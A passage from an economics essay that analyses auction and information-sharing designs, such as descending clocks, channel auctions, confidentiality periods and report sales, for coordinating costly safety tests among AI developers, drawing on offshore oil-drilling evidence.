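| 1 | 4 | 1% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 6% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 18% | 57% |
| 4 | 1 | 44% | 33% |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 92% | 4% |

Welfare falls below 63 per cent of the first best once a test costs more than about 2.7, or 54 per cent of the licence's expected value. Adding developers lowers welfare further. With a very large number of identical developers whose tests each cost 4, it is only 19 per cent of the first best.

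With private values, by contrast, the clock is fully efficient when developers are alike and use the same strategy, because a rival's failure does not make a developer less hopeful about its own test. The 63 per cent figure is therefore unreliable for a shared safety test whose results stay secret, especially if the test is expensive compared with what it might reveal.

### Whether bidders learn from silence

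These calculations assume that developers draw the right conclusions when nobody claims. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) studies people who find this difficult. They learn from events they observe but neglect what they could learn from events they only imagine.

They illustrate the difference with a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to trade. There are three equally likely situations, and a trade happens only if both players agree.

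| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's gain from trade | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Second player's gain from trade | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The first player can recognise situation 3 but cannot tell 1 from 2, and the second player can recognise situation 1 but cannot tell 2 from 3.

The first player agrees to trade only in situations 1 and 2. A second player who is unsure whether it is in situation 2 or 3 should refuse, because the first player will agree in situation 2, where the second player loses 1, but not in situation 3. A second player who overlooks this would see a one in four chance of gaining 3, a one in four chance of losing 1 and an even chance of no trade, for an average gain of 0.5. Cohen and Li cite laboratory experiments in which people often traded in similar games.

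The mistake is less likely if the second player sees the first player's offer before replying. Cohen and Li expect the second player to work out what the offer means and refuse it. They also cite experiments on common-value auctions in which people made fewer such mistakes when they could watch the bidding than when they submitted sealed bids.

A falling clock lets bidders watch one another in this way. In a Dutch auction for an item of common value, each time the price drops without a claim, the highest estimate any rival could have also falls, and Cohen and Li expect bidders to lower their own estimates in response. This is some reason to prefer a public clock to sealed bids. But silence is more ambiguous when information costs money, because a rival that has not claimed may have no estimate at all. The experiments Cohen and Li cite therefore give only indirect support for expecting AI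 developers to interpret silence correctly.

Ignoring silence could be costly. Suppose that Ash and Birch, each with a testing cost of 4, both test when the price reaches about 2, one just after the other, unless the licence has gone. If the licence is good, the first to test claims it and gains 10 − 4 = 6 before paying the seller. If it is worthless, both pay for a test. Expected welfare is

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1,

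so everyone together would be better off without the sale.

### Stopping the clock to test

An organiser could restore the guarantee by making failures public. Suppose a developer had to stop the clock before testing. If the test showed that the licence was good, the developer would buy it at the price on the stopped clock. Otherwise, it would publish the failure and the sale would end. While the price was falling, everyone would know that nobody had tested yet, so the lack of a buyer would not change the odds that the licence was good.

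For a licence worth 10 or nothing, a developer with testing cost c that stops the clock at price t expects to earn

0.5 × (10 − t) − c = 0.5 × (σ − t),

where σ is its strike price. This is exactly half of what a bidder would earn by winning an ordinary first-price auction at price t, if it already knew that the item was worth σ to it. Halving everyone's profits does not change anyone's best reply, so the two sales have the same equilibria and reach the same share of their first best.

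The results for first-price auctions therefore carry over. Every equilibrium reaches at least 63 per cent of the first best, and at least 86.5 per cent if the developers' costs are independent. No test is duplicated, though a developer with a higher cost may still stop the clock before one with a lower cost. When Ash and Birch both have a cost of 4, one of them stops the clock at 2 and they reach the first best of 1.

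Stopping the clock would also allow time for tests that take weeks. But the argument assumes that the licence is either good or worthless. If a test could reveal a middling value, a rival might still want the licence at a lower price, and ending the sale after one disappointing result would waste that value.

The organiser would also have to enforce the rule. A developer could test in secret before stopping the clock and stay silent about a failure. This would not increase its profit, but a rival might then repeat the test. A developer could also try to keep a good safeguard from its competitors by stopping the clock, skipping the test and reporting a failure. The organiser would therefore need evidence that the developer had run the test and reported the result honestly.

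## A developer that may deploy without testing

The guarantees for a falling clock depend on a rule that nobody may claim the item before testing it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the rule suits company takeovers, where the law often requires buyers to finish their checks, but not car sales, where a buyer may skip the inspection. A software developer is often like the car buyer, because it can install a safeguard and release its product without testing either.

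Skipping a test saves money, so the first best can be higher when testing is optional. In the earlier example, developer A's test cost 15 and revealed a value of 55 or 100, while developer B's cost 20 and revealed 240 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The best plan gained 78. If A may take the licence untested, the best plan has B test and, if B fails, gives the licence straight to A:

0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 77.5 − 20 = 90.

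This is more than the expected highest covered call value, which was the upper limit on welfare when testing was compulsory.

### When the price is too low to justify a test

Suppose a developer can buy a licence at price t. A test protects it from paying t for something worth less, so testing beats buying blind only if the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost:

E[(t − v)⁺] > c.

The price at which the two sides are equal is a lower counterpart to the strike price. For B, 0.8 × t = 20, so t = 25. B should test at prices between 25 and its strike price of 140, and buy without testing below 25. For A, 0.5 × (t − 55) = 15, so t = 85. This is above A's strike price of 70, so A should not test at any price. It should buy untested at any price below 77.5.

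A falling price thus encourages testing at first and discourages it later. The effect is weaker if a bad licence can cost the developer money. If B lost 100 on failure instead of nothing, it would never buy the licence without testing, because an untested licence would be worth 0.2 × 240 − 0.8 × 100 = −32 on average.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a two-bidder example to show why this is a problem for the clock. Ash can pay 1 to learn whether a licence is worth 10 or nothing to it, with equal chance. (The figures are illustrative.) Birch already knows that the licence is worth w to it. A planner who knew w would do one of the following:

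- If w is below 2, give the licence to Ash untested.
- If w is between 2 and 8, have Ash test, and give the licence to Birch if the test fails.
- If w is above 8, give the licence to Birch.

At w = 5, for example, the test raises welfare from 5 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 6.5. It would lower welfare from 5 to 4.5 at w = 1, and from 9 to 8.5 at w = 9.

Ash therefore needs to know that Birch's value is neither too high nor too low. On a falling clock, Birch's silence gradually rules out high values, but low values remain possible until the sale ends. If Ash tests, it may be paying to avoid a mistake that would have cost almost nothing.

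If Ash finds value v with probability p, the range in which it should test runs from 1/(1 − p) to v − 1/p. This range exists only if v is greater than 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 in this example. Kleinberg and colleagues require only that p be greater than 1/v.

### A guarantee of 32 per cent

Proposition 7 of Kleinberg and colleagues gives a guarantee for a single item when bidders may skip a one-stage test. Every equilibrium of the falling clock reaches at least

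1/2 − 1/(2e) ≈ 32 per cent

of the first best. The proof has three steps.

1. Any plan gains something from developers that test and something from developers that do not. The first part is at most the expected highest covered call value. The second is at most what the licence would bring if it went, untested, to the developer with the highest expected value.
2. Every equilibrium reaches at least 63 per cent of each limit taken separately. A developer can always follow the random-discount plan from the timber section, using either its covered call value or its expected value without a test.
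3. Twice the equilibrium welfare is therefore at least 63 per cent of the two limits together, and the first best is no larger than their sum.

The result is often too pessimistic, because the two limits can overlap. The limits for A and B are 78 and 77.5, which add up to 155.5, while the first best is only 90. Step 2 alone guarantees 0.632 × 78 = 49.3, or about 55 per cent of the first best.

In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no practical method for finding a single searcher's best plan when tests are optional. In *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, Fu, Li and Liu (2022) prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough for every large case. They also give a method that comes as close to the best plan as desired in a reasonable time.

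Simpler plans also do well. In a committing plan, the searcher picks in advance at most one option that it will take only untested, and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) shows that the best such plan always reaches at least 63 per cent of the first best. A 2022 paper with the same main title raises that guarantee to 80 per cent. For A and B, committing to take A's option untested achieves the full 90.

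The 80 per cent result can be combined with the proof of Proposition 7, although none of these papers does so. If the developers know each other's testing costs and odds, they know which of them the best committing plan would leave untested. That developer can consider claiming without a test while the others consider testing first. The clock then reaches at least 0.8 × 63, or about 51 per cent, of the first best. When costs are private, the developers cannot tell which of them should skip the test, so this argument fails and the proven guarantee remains 32 per cent.

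Outside laboratories could also sell test reports to a developer choosing among several components. *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2026) studies such sales and points out that a report's price affects both what a buyer learns about the components and whether it chooses an untested one. The paper is about the seller's revenue, so it offers no welfare guarantee for competing developers.

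### A price that closes in from both sides

Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that prices converging from above and below might work better than either kind of clock. Azevedo, Pennock and colleagues developed this idea in *Channel Auctions* (2019). A channel auction has an upper price that falls and a lower price that rises.

1. Every bidder starts in the auction and may drop out at any time. A bidder that stays in commits to buying at the lower price.
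2. Any remaining bidder may end the sale by claiming the item at the upper price.
3. If only one bidder remains, it gets the item at the lower price.
4. If the two prices meet first, the auctioneer picks one of the remaining bidders at random to buy at that price.

The upper price protects a bidder from testing an item it cannot afford. The bidder also knows from the lower price that the item will not be so cheap that testing it would be pointless.

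In the model by Azevedo and colleagues, one bidder must pay to learn its value, and two rivals share a known value. Suppose Ash has the same test as before, and the licence is worth w to both Birch and Cedar, where w is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 9. Both rivals know w, and competition between them drives the price to w.

In the channel auction, the upper price first falls to Ash's strike price of 8. If w is 9, Birch or Cedar claims the licence before the price reaches 8. Otherwise, the lower price rises from zero. If w is 1, both rivals drop out at that price and Ash takes the licence untested. If they are still in when it reaches 2, Ash knows that w is 5 and runs its test. The table shows total welfare in each case.

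| Rivals' value w | Channel auction (and first best) | Rising price only | Falling price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 |
| **Average** | **6.83** | **6.67** | **6.33** |

With only a rising price, Ash tests before it can distinguish a w of 5 from a w of 9, so it sometimes pays for a test it should have skipped. With only a falling price, it never tests, because it gains more on average by waiting in case w is 1.

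A rising price can also lead to too few tests. In an example from Azevedo and colleagues, the uninformed bidder is a collector whose value is anywhere between $0 and $100 and whose inspection costs $10. Once the price passes $1, her rivals' value can only be $50.10 or $100. An inspection would be worth $12.45 to her in the first case and nothing in the second, so on average it is worth less than $10, and she drops out. If the upper price has already fallen to $99 without a claim, she knows the first case applies and pays for the inspection.

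Azevedo and colleagues describe their model as closer to an example than a general analysis, and say it favours the channel auction. Only one bidder in the model has anything to learn, and the auctioneer must know her strike price to decide where to stop the upper price. They show that one equilibrium reaches the first best, but not that every equilibrium does well. For several developers with private testing costs, the channel auction therefore has no guarantee comparable to the clock's 32 per cent.

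### Harm to people outside the sale

All these welfare measures count only the participants' gains and losses. This limitation matters more when a developer can deploy without testing, because a defective product may harm people who took no part in the sale.

Suppose a test costs 2 and would reveal a defect that has a 5 per cent chance of being present. A defective product would do harm of 100, of which the developer would bear 20. Deployment is worth 10 to the developer before any harm. If the test revealed a defect, the developer would give up the 10 and avoid its own loss of 20, so before its cost the test is worth

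0.05 × (20 − 10) = 0.5

to the developer. To society it is worth

0.05 × (100 − 10) = 4.5.

The developer will not pay 2 for a test that brings it a benefit of 0.5, although the test would leave society 2.5 better off. A welfare bound would not reflect this loss, because it would count a gain of 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 from untested deployment and only 7.5 from testing first. A sale that led to no testing could therefore score 100 per cent of the first best.

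The developer would test voluntarily if it had to bear at least half of the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why even making it pay for all the damage it causes may not be enough. Developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. If this developer thought the chance of a defect was 1 per cent, it would value the test at only 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 under full liability. Limited liability weakens the incentive further. If the developer could never lose more than the 10 it earned, a defect would at worst cancel its gain, so the test would be worth nothing to it.

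Guerreiro and colleagues prefer direct control to charging developers in advance for expected damage, because the right charge depends on the developer's beliefs as well as the regulator's own estimate of the risk. A developer that could lower its charge by sounding pessimistic would do so. Under direct control, the regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. After the trial, it either approves the product or has it withdrawn. In their model, this reaches the social optimum even when developers' beliefs are private and their liability is limited.

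Their rule requires a trial when the expected harm to everyone from an additional user exceeds the benefit to that user. It does not carry over directly to a test before release. In the example above, expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and deployment is worth 10, so their rule would allow immediate release. It does so because in their model a full release reveals the same information as a trial, and the regulator can still withdraw the product later. A trial also exposes its users to harm, so the regulator limits its size. If a laboratory test harms nobody, the regulator would require it whenever the harm it is expected to prevent, less the benefits lost by not deploying, exceeds its cost. In the example, that difference is 4.5 and the test costs 2, so the regulator would require the test.

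An owner that required proof of a completed test before handing over a licence would restore the rule behind the 63 per cent guarantee. The requirement raises welfare by 2.5 in the example with outside harm, but it lowers the first best from 90 to 78 in the example with A and B, where nobody else is at risk.

### When laboratories share the danger

Developers also impose risks on one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several AI laboratories racing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy every laboratory's stake. With N laboratories, each takes into account only 1/N of the danger its own speed adds.

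The model is about the speed of research, not testing, but it indicates how large a safety benefit a laboratory would want before accepting a delay. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. With three laboratories and illustrative inputs, the minimum reductions for a month's delay are as follows.

- A rule that binds all three and maximises their joint payoff accepts the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points.
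- A laboratory that decides alone, but whose chance of the prize does not depend on speed, requires 0.75 points.
- A laboratory that is also racing for the prize requires 8.3 points.

Under a joint rule, the laboratories would agree to a test that takes a month and lowers the cumulative hazard by 1 point, but each would refuse it while racing. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of the 75 per cent in the main case, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of 1.7 points, so it would still refuse this test.

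Gan notes that even the joint rule leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. A clock that coordinated the laboratories perfectly could therefore still lead to too little testing.

Requiring more safety work may also have a smaller effect than expected. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Part of the benefit disappears because the laboratories also raise the share they use to make their models more capable, from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share for safety and a joint limit on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

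### Staged tests, several items and mistakes

Other assumptions are easier to relax, as long as testing stays compulsory. For example, the 63 per cent guarantee of Kleinberg and colleagues also covers tests done in stages, if the winner completes every stage.

Suppose a screen costs 2 and has an even chance of a promising result. A full test then costs 5 and has a 0.2 chance of showing that the licence is worth 100. After a poor screen, the licence is certain to be worth nothing. The strike price for starting the screen is 55, because

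0.5 × (0.2 × (100 − 55) − 5) = 2.

After a promising screen, the strike price rises to 75, since 0.2 × (100 − 75) = 5. A developer that starts when the price is 55 or less should therefore continue immediately if the screen is promising. If the developer may stop after the screen and deploy anyway, neither guarantee applies, because Proposition 7 covers only single-stage tests.

The guarantee of about 43 per cent, or (1 − e⁻²)/2, for several different items comes from a sale in which one falling price applies to all of them. When a developer claims an item, both leave the sale and the price keeps falling for the rest.

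Some of the loss can occur even if everyone claims honestly. Suppose component X is worth 10 to Ash and 9 to Birch, while component Y is worth 9 to Ash and nothing to Birch. If each developer claims a component when the price reaches its full value to them, Ash takes X at 10 and Birch is left with Y. Their total value is 10, but it would have been 18 if Ash had taken Y and Birch had taken X. Matching the highest values first can lose up to half of the highest possible total.

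The guarantee for one item falls to 50 per cent if developers make mistakes but still earn at least 70 per cent of their best possible profit. The table also covers the other two settings.

| Setting | Best replies | At least 70% of best profit |
|---|---|---|
| One item, test required | 63% | 50% |
| Several different items, test required | 43% | 38% |
| One item, test optional | 32% | 25% |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove the results in the first two rows. The 25 per cent figure follows from the same argument as Proposition 7, but it is not in their paper.

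A developer that loses money on average does not meet the 70 per cent condition, because it can always earn zero by staying out. The guarantees therefore cover developers whose timing is somewhat poor, but not those that habitually pay for tests they should have skipped.

### Tests that take weeks

If tests are instant, a developer that finds a high value can claim the licence at the price when it started testing. But if the test takes three weeks and the clock keeps running, a rival may claim the licence first.

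For developer B, an even chance of losing the licence during the test would halve the probability that the test pays off, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the price barely moved in that time, the highest price at which B could afford to start would solve

0.1 × (240 − t) = 20,

so t = 40 instead of 140. B would wait much longer to begin, and two developers might be testing at once when the first result would have been enough. The cap on the price no longer protects B, because it cannot be sure of getting the licence at any price.

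Pausing the clock during each test would restore that protection, but it would reveal information that the original clock hides. The pause shows that a developer is testing, and the price at that moment is a clue to that developer's strike price. If the clock restarts, everyone can infer that the test result did not justify claiming at that price.

The harm from this depends on whether the developers value the licence in the same way. If it is either good for all of them or worthless to all, a public failure prevents duplicated tests, as in the last section. With private values, the information mainly helps rivals get a lower price. If B pauses the clock at 60 and the clock then restarts, A knows that the licence is worth nothing to B. If A has no other rivals, it can wait until the price is almost zero. The right developer still gets the licence, but the owner loses nearly all its revenue.

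With more than two developers, a public failure may also change how long the others wait, so a developer with a lower value might win. The proof of the 63 per cent guarantee does not cover such reactions, because it relies on rivals being unable to see who has tested. *High Welfare Matching Markets via Descending Price* guarantees one eighth of the first best in markets where participants choose one another, but this also relies on participants seeing nobody else's bids before they are matched.

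A developer could also misuse pauses to delay its competitors, so an organiser would need to limit their length or charge for them. Kleinberg and colleagues mention another drawback of a long sale in their conclusion, which is that outside information may arrive while the sale is under way. If an independent researcher might publish a flaw in the safeguard next month, a developer has a reason to put off its own test until then. Kleinberg and colleagues say their results offer qualitative insight for slow markets, but not direct guidance on designing one.

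## Offshore oil drilling and the wait for a neighbour's result

A developer has a particularly strong reason to put off a test when it will soon get a rival's result for free. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico were in this position for decades. Neighbouring tracts often share the same geology, so when one company drills a well, its neighbours learn about their own chances of finding oil.

### Undrilled leases in the Gulf of Mexico

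*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) traces what companies did with 2,255 leases in the waters off Texas and Louisiana, which the American government sold between 1954 and 1979. Each lease covered about 5,000 acres in an area where nobody had drilled. Companies could run seismic surveys before the sale but could not drill. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only about half of the explored tracts were worth developing.

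A company had five years to start exploring, after which the tract went back to the government. Drilling a well took about three months, so there was time to drill about 20 wells one after another. A single owner of two neighbouring tracts would have drilled the first and used the result to decide whether to drill the second. In Hendricks and Porter's model, such an owner never waits beyond the second quarter.

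The companies instead explored many tracts soon after the sale, slowed down, and then hurried to drill just before the deadline. The table shows the share of still undrilled tracts that they drilled in each year of the lease, calculated from Hendricks and Porter's counts for the smallest and largest groups of tracts.

| Tracts sold in one area in one year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
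|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| More than 20 | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Quarterly drilling peaked in the 20th and last quarter. Companies never explored 24.3 per cent of the tracts, although the winning bids on those tracts averaged $2.86 million.

If neighbours had agreed on an order, they could have finished exploring a small group of tracts well before the deadline. Drilling ended before the fifth year in about 65 per cent of the groups with ten or fewer tracts. Hendricks and Porter accept that companies may have coordinated where there were very few tracts. Drilling continued into the fifth year in 23 of the 30 largest groups.

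Companies drilled the most promising tracts first. This would be a simpler explanation for the slowdown, but it would not explain the rush at the end. The tracts they drilled in the last year were noticeably poorer, as one would expect if companies had put off drilling doubtful tracts in the hope of learning more.

The evidence that companies learned from their neighbours is less clear. Over the years, the size of a company's own bid became a weaker predictor of whether it would drill, and drilling nearby became more important. But companies responded more to the number of wells nearby than to the number of successful ones. Hendricks and Porter suggest this is because a company could see a neighbour's rig at once but might hear about a discovery later.

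Neighbouring companies may also have had a reason to hurry, because a company that pumps oil from a shared reservoir leaves less for the others. *Do Firms Interact Strategically?* (Lin, 2019) considers this extraction effect as well as the effect of information. A safety finding gives AI developers no such reason to hurry, because they can all use it at once.

### Why a small chance of a free result is enough

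Hendricks and Porter explain the delay with a model of two companies that own one tract each. Let V be a company's expected gain from drilling now and W its expected gain if it can see the neighbour's result first. A gain one quarter later is worth only β times as much. If the neighbour drills in a given quarter with probability q, the company is indifferent between drilling and waiting when

V = β[qW + (1 − q)V].

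They put V at $3.65 million and β at 0.99. A company that sees the neighbour's result first has about an even chance of avoiding a $1.5 million dry hole, so W is about $750,000 higher than V. The equation then gives a q of about 0.05. Waiting costs about $36,500 in lost interest per quarter, which is roughly what a 5 per cent chance of saving $750,000 is worth.

In equilibrium, each company therefore drills with a probability of only 5 per cent per quarter until the last quarter. The chance that both are still waiting when the last quarter begins is about 15 per cent. If they are, both drill at once, too late to learn from each other.

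The companies had ways to cooperate. Most of them could legally bid together, and *Essays on the Role of Information*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, describes institutions for sharing exploration results as quite common in the industry. Owners of tracts above a single reservoir often agreed to divide its revenue. But these agreements applied to only 383 of the 2,255 tracts and did not cover the wider area where a well would be informative.

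Hendricks and Porter suggest two obstacles. Companies interpreted the same seismic data differently, so they would have struggled to agree on how to split the gains. A company that explained its interpretation might also have lost an advantage in the next auction. AI developers could have a similar concern if planning a joint test meant revealing how they look for flaws.

### One finding for two developers

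Suppose a finding is worth 1 to each of two developers. Each developer's test costs between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and only that developer knows the cost. Both decide once, at the same time, whether to test.

If results stay secret, both always test, because the cost is never more than 1. Each gains 0.5 on average, so welfare is 1.

Now suppose that both receive any result for free. A developer that tests gains 1 − c, where c is its cost. A developer that does not test gains 1 if the other one does, which happens with probability p. It should therefore test when c is below 1 − p. If both use the same cutoff, p is equal to that cutoff, which must then be 1/2. Nobody tests in 25 per cent of cases, and both test in another 25 per cent. Each developer spends 0.125 on testing on average, so welfare is

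2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.25.

A planner would always have the developer with the lower cost run the test. That cost averages 1/3, so the first-best outcome is worth 2 − 1/3 = 1.67 on average. Free sharing achieves 75 per cent of this value, compared with 60 per cent under secrecy. Under free sharing, four fifths of the shortfall comes from cases where neither developer tests, and the rest from cases where both do.

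With ten developers, each would test only if its cost was below about 0.18, and the chance that nobody tests would fall to about 14 per cent. It falls because a large group is likely to include a developer with a very low cost. In the volunteer's dilemma of the first section, where every developer had the same known cost, the chance that nobody tests rose with the number of developers.

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, study a more general version of this decision. Each of n people can pay to check a claim, and the result reaches everyone else with probability ρ. If a is the probability that a person would check without any sharing, the probability p that they check with sharing solves

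p = a(1 − ρp)ⁿ⁻¹.

With two developers and full sharing, p = a/(1 + a), which approaches 1/2, the cutoff given above, as a approaches 1. This equilibrium is provably the only one when a is below 1. When a is exactly 1, as in the example, other equilibria exist. In one of them, one developer always tests and the other never does, which raises welfare to 1.5. Even a slight chance that a test costs more than it is worth removes these better equilibria.

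Wider sharing can leave people less informed but better off. With two people and a = 0.8, each learns the truth 80 per cent of the time without sharing and about 69 per cent with full sharing. They gain overall because they spend less on checking.

The public may prefer secrecy. In the example with two developers, both always have the finding under secrecy, but under free sharing neither has it a quarter of the time. If each developer without the finding caused harm h to outsiders, the expected harm under sharing would be 0.5h. Secrecy would then be better for society as a whole if h were above 0.5.

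### Waiting for the other to give in

If developers can wait, they are in what game theorists call a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will give in first. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) is the classic application to a shared benefit. In their model, the party with the lowest cost eventually acts, but only after a delay.

Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, sets out the trade-off behind the delay. Suppose the finding is worth v, the test costs c and future gains lose value at a rate r. By waiting a moment longer, a developer may save c if somebody else tests in the meantime, but it delays its own net gain of v − c. If h is the rate at which the others are likely to test, the two effects balance when

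ch = r(v − c).

Li assumes that players know one another's costs but not how much they value the result. The same condition can be applied to the example above, where v is 1 and costs are private. A developer with cost c then waits for a time T given by

rT = 1/(1 − c) + ln(1 − c) − 1.

If r is 10 per cent per month, a developer with a cost of 0.1 waits about two days before it tests. At a cost of 0.25 it waits two weeks, at 0.5 three months and at 0.75 sixteen months. The developer with the lower cost always tests, and the other never does. Welfare is 1.40, higher than when each had only one chance to decide, and all of the remaining loss comes from delay.

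Adding participants does not necessarily remove the delay. Li shows that when everyone faces the same test cost, the share of the finding's value lost to waiting in a very large group approaches that cost divided by the highest value anyone might place on the finding. If a test costs $300,000 and that highest value is $1 million, the loss approaches 30 per cent.

Expectations also affect who pays. Li finds that a player has to act sooner if others believe it values the result highly, because they hold out longer when they expect it to act. An AI company with a reputation for taking safety seriously might end up paying for tests that its rivals also need.

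The developer with the lower cost avoids duplication in this example because each developer can see immediately when the other has acted. Duplication returns if both can start before either sees what the other has done. Patrick Bolton and Joseph Farrell showed in 1990 that privately known costs can then lead to duplication as well as delay.

Suppose the two developers have two rounds in which to test, and gains in the second are worth 90 per cent as much. Each tests in the first round if its cost is below 0.24, and in the second if its cost is below 0.57 and there is still no result. Both test in the same round in about 17 per cent of cases, and neither tests in about 19 per cent. In another 28 per cent, one developer tests, but only in the second round. Welfare is 1.31.

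### When cheaper tests or published results do harm

Lukyanov and Safaryan show that making tests cheaper can backfire because of how the owner of a product responds. In their model, the owner wants people to accept its product and pays for any evidence it publishes. After seeing that evidence, each person decides whether to pay for a check.

Suppose a safeguard has a 20 per cent chance of working, and developers adopt it if they think the chance is at least 50 per cent. A developer loses 1 if it makes the wrong decision. The following figures come from Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas, with illustrative inputs.

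| | Checks cost 0 to 0.83 | Checks cost 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner publishes | Evidence that either rules the safeguard out or raises its chance of working to 50% | Nothing |
| Chance that a developer checks | 24% | 40% |
| Chance that it learns the truth | 84% | 40% |
| Its average loss, including checks | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Developers check more often but know less, because the owner has stopped publishing. This happens only for some combinations of costs and initial odds. Lukyanov and Safaryan also find cases where sharing the developers' own results more widely leads the owner to publish more.

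Publishing a finding can do harm even if the owner's behaviour does not change. Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*, consider two companies that each own one part of a system. The system fails if either part is broken, and a failure costs each company 1. Each company can repair its own part for 0.3. The first part is broken with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.9.

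Before anyone inspects the parts, the only equilibrium is for both companies to repair, at a cost of 0.3 each. The second company would repair its part even if it expected the first to do nothing, because the first company's part might already be working. The first company then has a reason to repair too.

Now suppose a free inspection shows everyone that the first part is broken. The second company's repair is then worthless unless the first company also repairs. Both companies repairing is still an equilibrium, but now neither repairing is one too, and it raises each company's cost from 0.3 to 1. An AI product that relied on one company's filter and another's monitoring could have the same problem.

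The inspection is harmful only if it leads the companies into the worse equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues show that paying the first company slightly more than 0.2 to repair its part would rule out that equilibrium. An organiser that publishes a flaw may therefore also need to arrange its repair.

Another example in the paper shows how new information can end a cost-sharing arrangement. Two commuters share transport that costs 5, so each pays 2.5. The second commuter also has two private options, one costing 2 and the other 6, but does not know which is which. After learning which one costs 2, the second commuter switches to it. The first then switches to a private option costing 4, and their total cost rises from 5 to 6. Two developers sharing the cost of an outside laboratory could lose their arrangement in the same way if one discovered a cheaper test that suited only its own product.

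### Why nobody claims on a falling price

A descending clock works by offering something that a developer can lose to a rival, but there is nothing to lose if everyone receives the finding for free. Suppose that, in the two-developer example, an organiser sells the right to run the test at a falling price and then gives the result to both developers. A developer that claims the right at price t gains 1 − t − c. If it waits until the price is zero, it gains 1 if the other developer has already claimed, or 1 − c if it runs the test itself. Waiting is better in both cases, so neither developer claims at any price above zero.

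Once the price reaches zero, the developers face the same choice as before, except that the organiser can prevent duplication. If the organiser accepts only one claim and draws lots when both come forward, each developer claims when its cost is below about 0.59. Nobody claims in 17 per cent of cases, and welfare is 1.41. The improvement over 1.25 comes entirely from registering who will test, rather than from the falling price.

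The organiser could make the price matter again by giving the winner exclusive use of the finding and barring the other developer from testing. The developer with the lower cost would then claim first, as the clock is designed to ensure. But welfare would be only 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, whereas the two developers would together gain 1 by testing in secret without an organiser.

### Exclusive access for a period

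Exclusive use could also be temporary. Suppose, in the two-developer example, that a developer that doesn't test gets the other's finding for free, but only after it has lost half its value. Each developer then tests if its cost is below 2/3. The chance that nobody tests falls from 25 to 11 per cent, but the chance that both test rises from 25 to 44 per cent, and welfare falls from 1.25 to 1.11. With these figures, any period of exclusivity makes the developers worse off as a group.

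The British government has long used such a confidentiality period for oil wells. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) studies North Sea drilling from 1964 to 1990. A company could keep the data from an exploration well confidential for about five years, after which they became public. Hodgson estimates that, despite this confidentiality, rivals had a 64 per cent chance of learning a well's result.

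He then simulates two alternatives. Without any incentive to wait for one another's results, companies would have explored about a year and a half earlier, and the industry's surplus would have been 52 per cent higher. If they had seen all of one another's results without becoming more inclined to wait, the surplus would have been 24 per cent higher. A real policy cannot easily achieve both gains, because sharing results sooner also gives companies more reason to wait.

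When Hodgson simulates different confidentiality periods and accounts for both effects, immediate publication does best, raising the surplus by 28 per cent. But a period of seven and a half years also does better than any slightly shorter or longer one. The actual period of about five years did worse than some shorter and some longer periods, so a compromise between secrecy and openness is not necessarily safe. The model covers one industry, in which a dry well mainly wastes money, whereas an AI developer that keeps a serious flaw secret for months leaves its rivals' users exposed.

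Exclusivity may also be hard to maintain. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players cannot see one another's results, but they can see who keeps experimenting. A player that continues reveals, one period late, that it has had a success. Similarly, if Ash tested a component and then built it into its next product, Birch could infer that the test had gone well.

### Paying for the report or for the test

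A developer that has run a test could sell its report. Selling reports helps most when a test costs more than it is worth to any one developer, because the expected income may persuade one of them to run it. But it is hard to set a price when the seller does not know what it would cost the buyer to run its own test.

Suppose that, in the two-developer example, Ash has tested and can make Birch a single offer to sell its report. A price of 0.5 earns Ash the most on average. Birch buys the report half the time. The other half, its own test costs less than 0.5, so it repeats the work. If the organiser had chosen Ash at random, welfare would be 1.375 with the sale, compared with 1.5 if Ash had to publish for free and Birch could count on that.

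*Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) finds a similar limit in oil exploration. When companies clearly own the information from their wells and can bargain over it, they no longer drill too little. They may still drill too much, because each has a reason to hide what it already knows.

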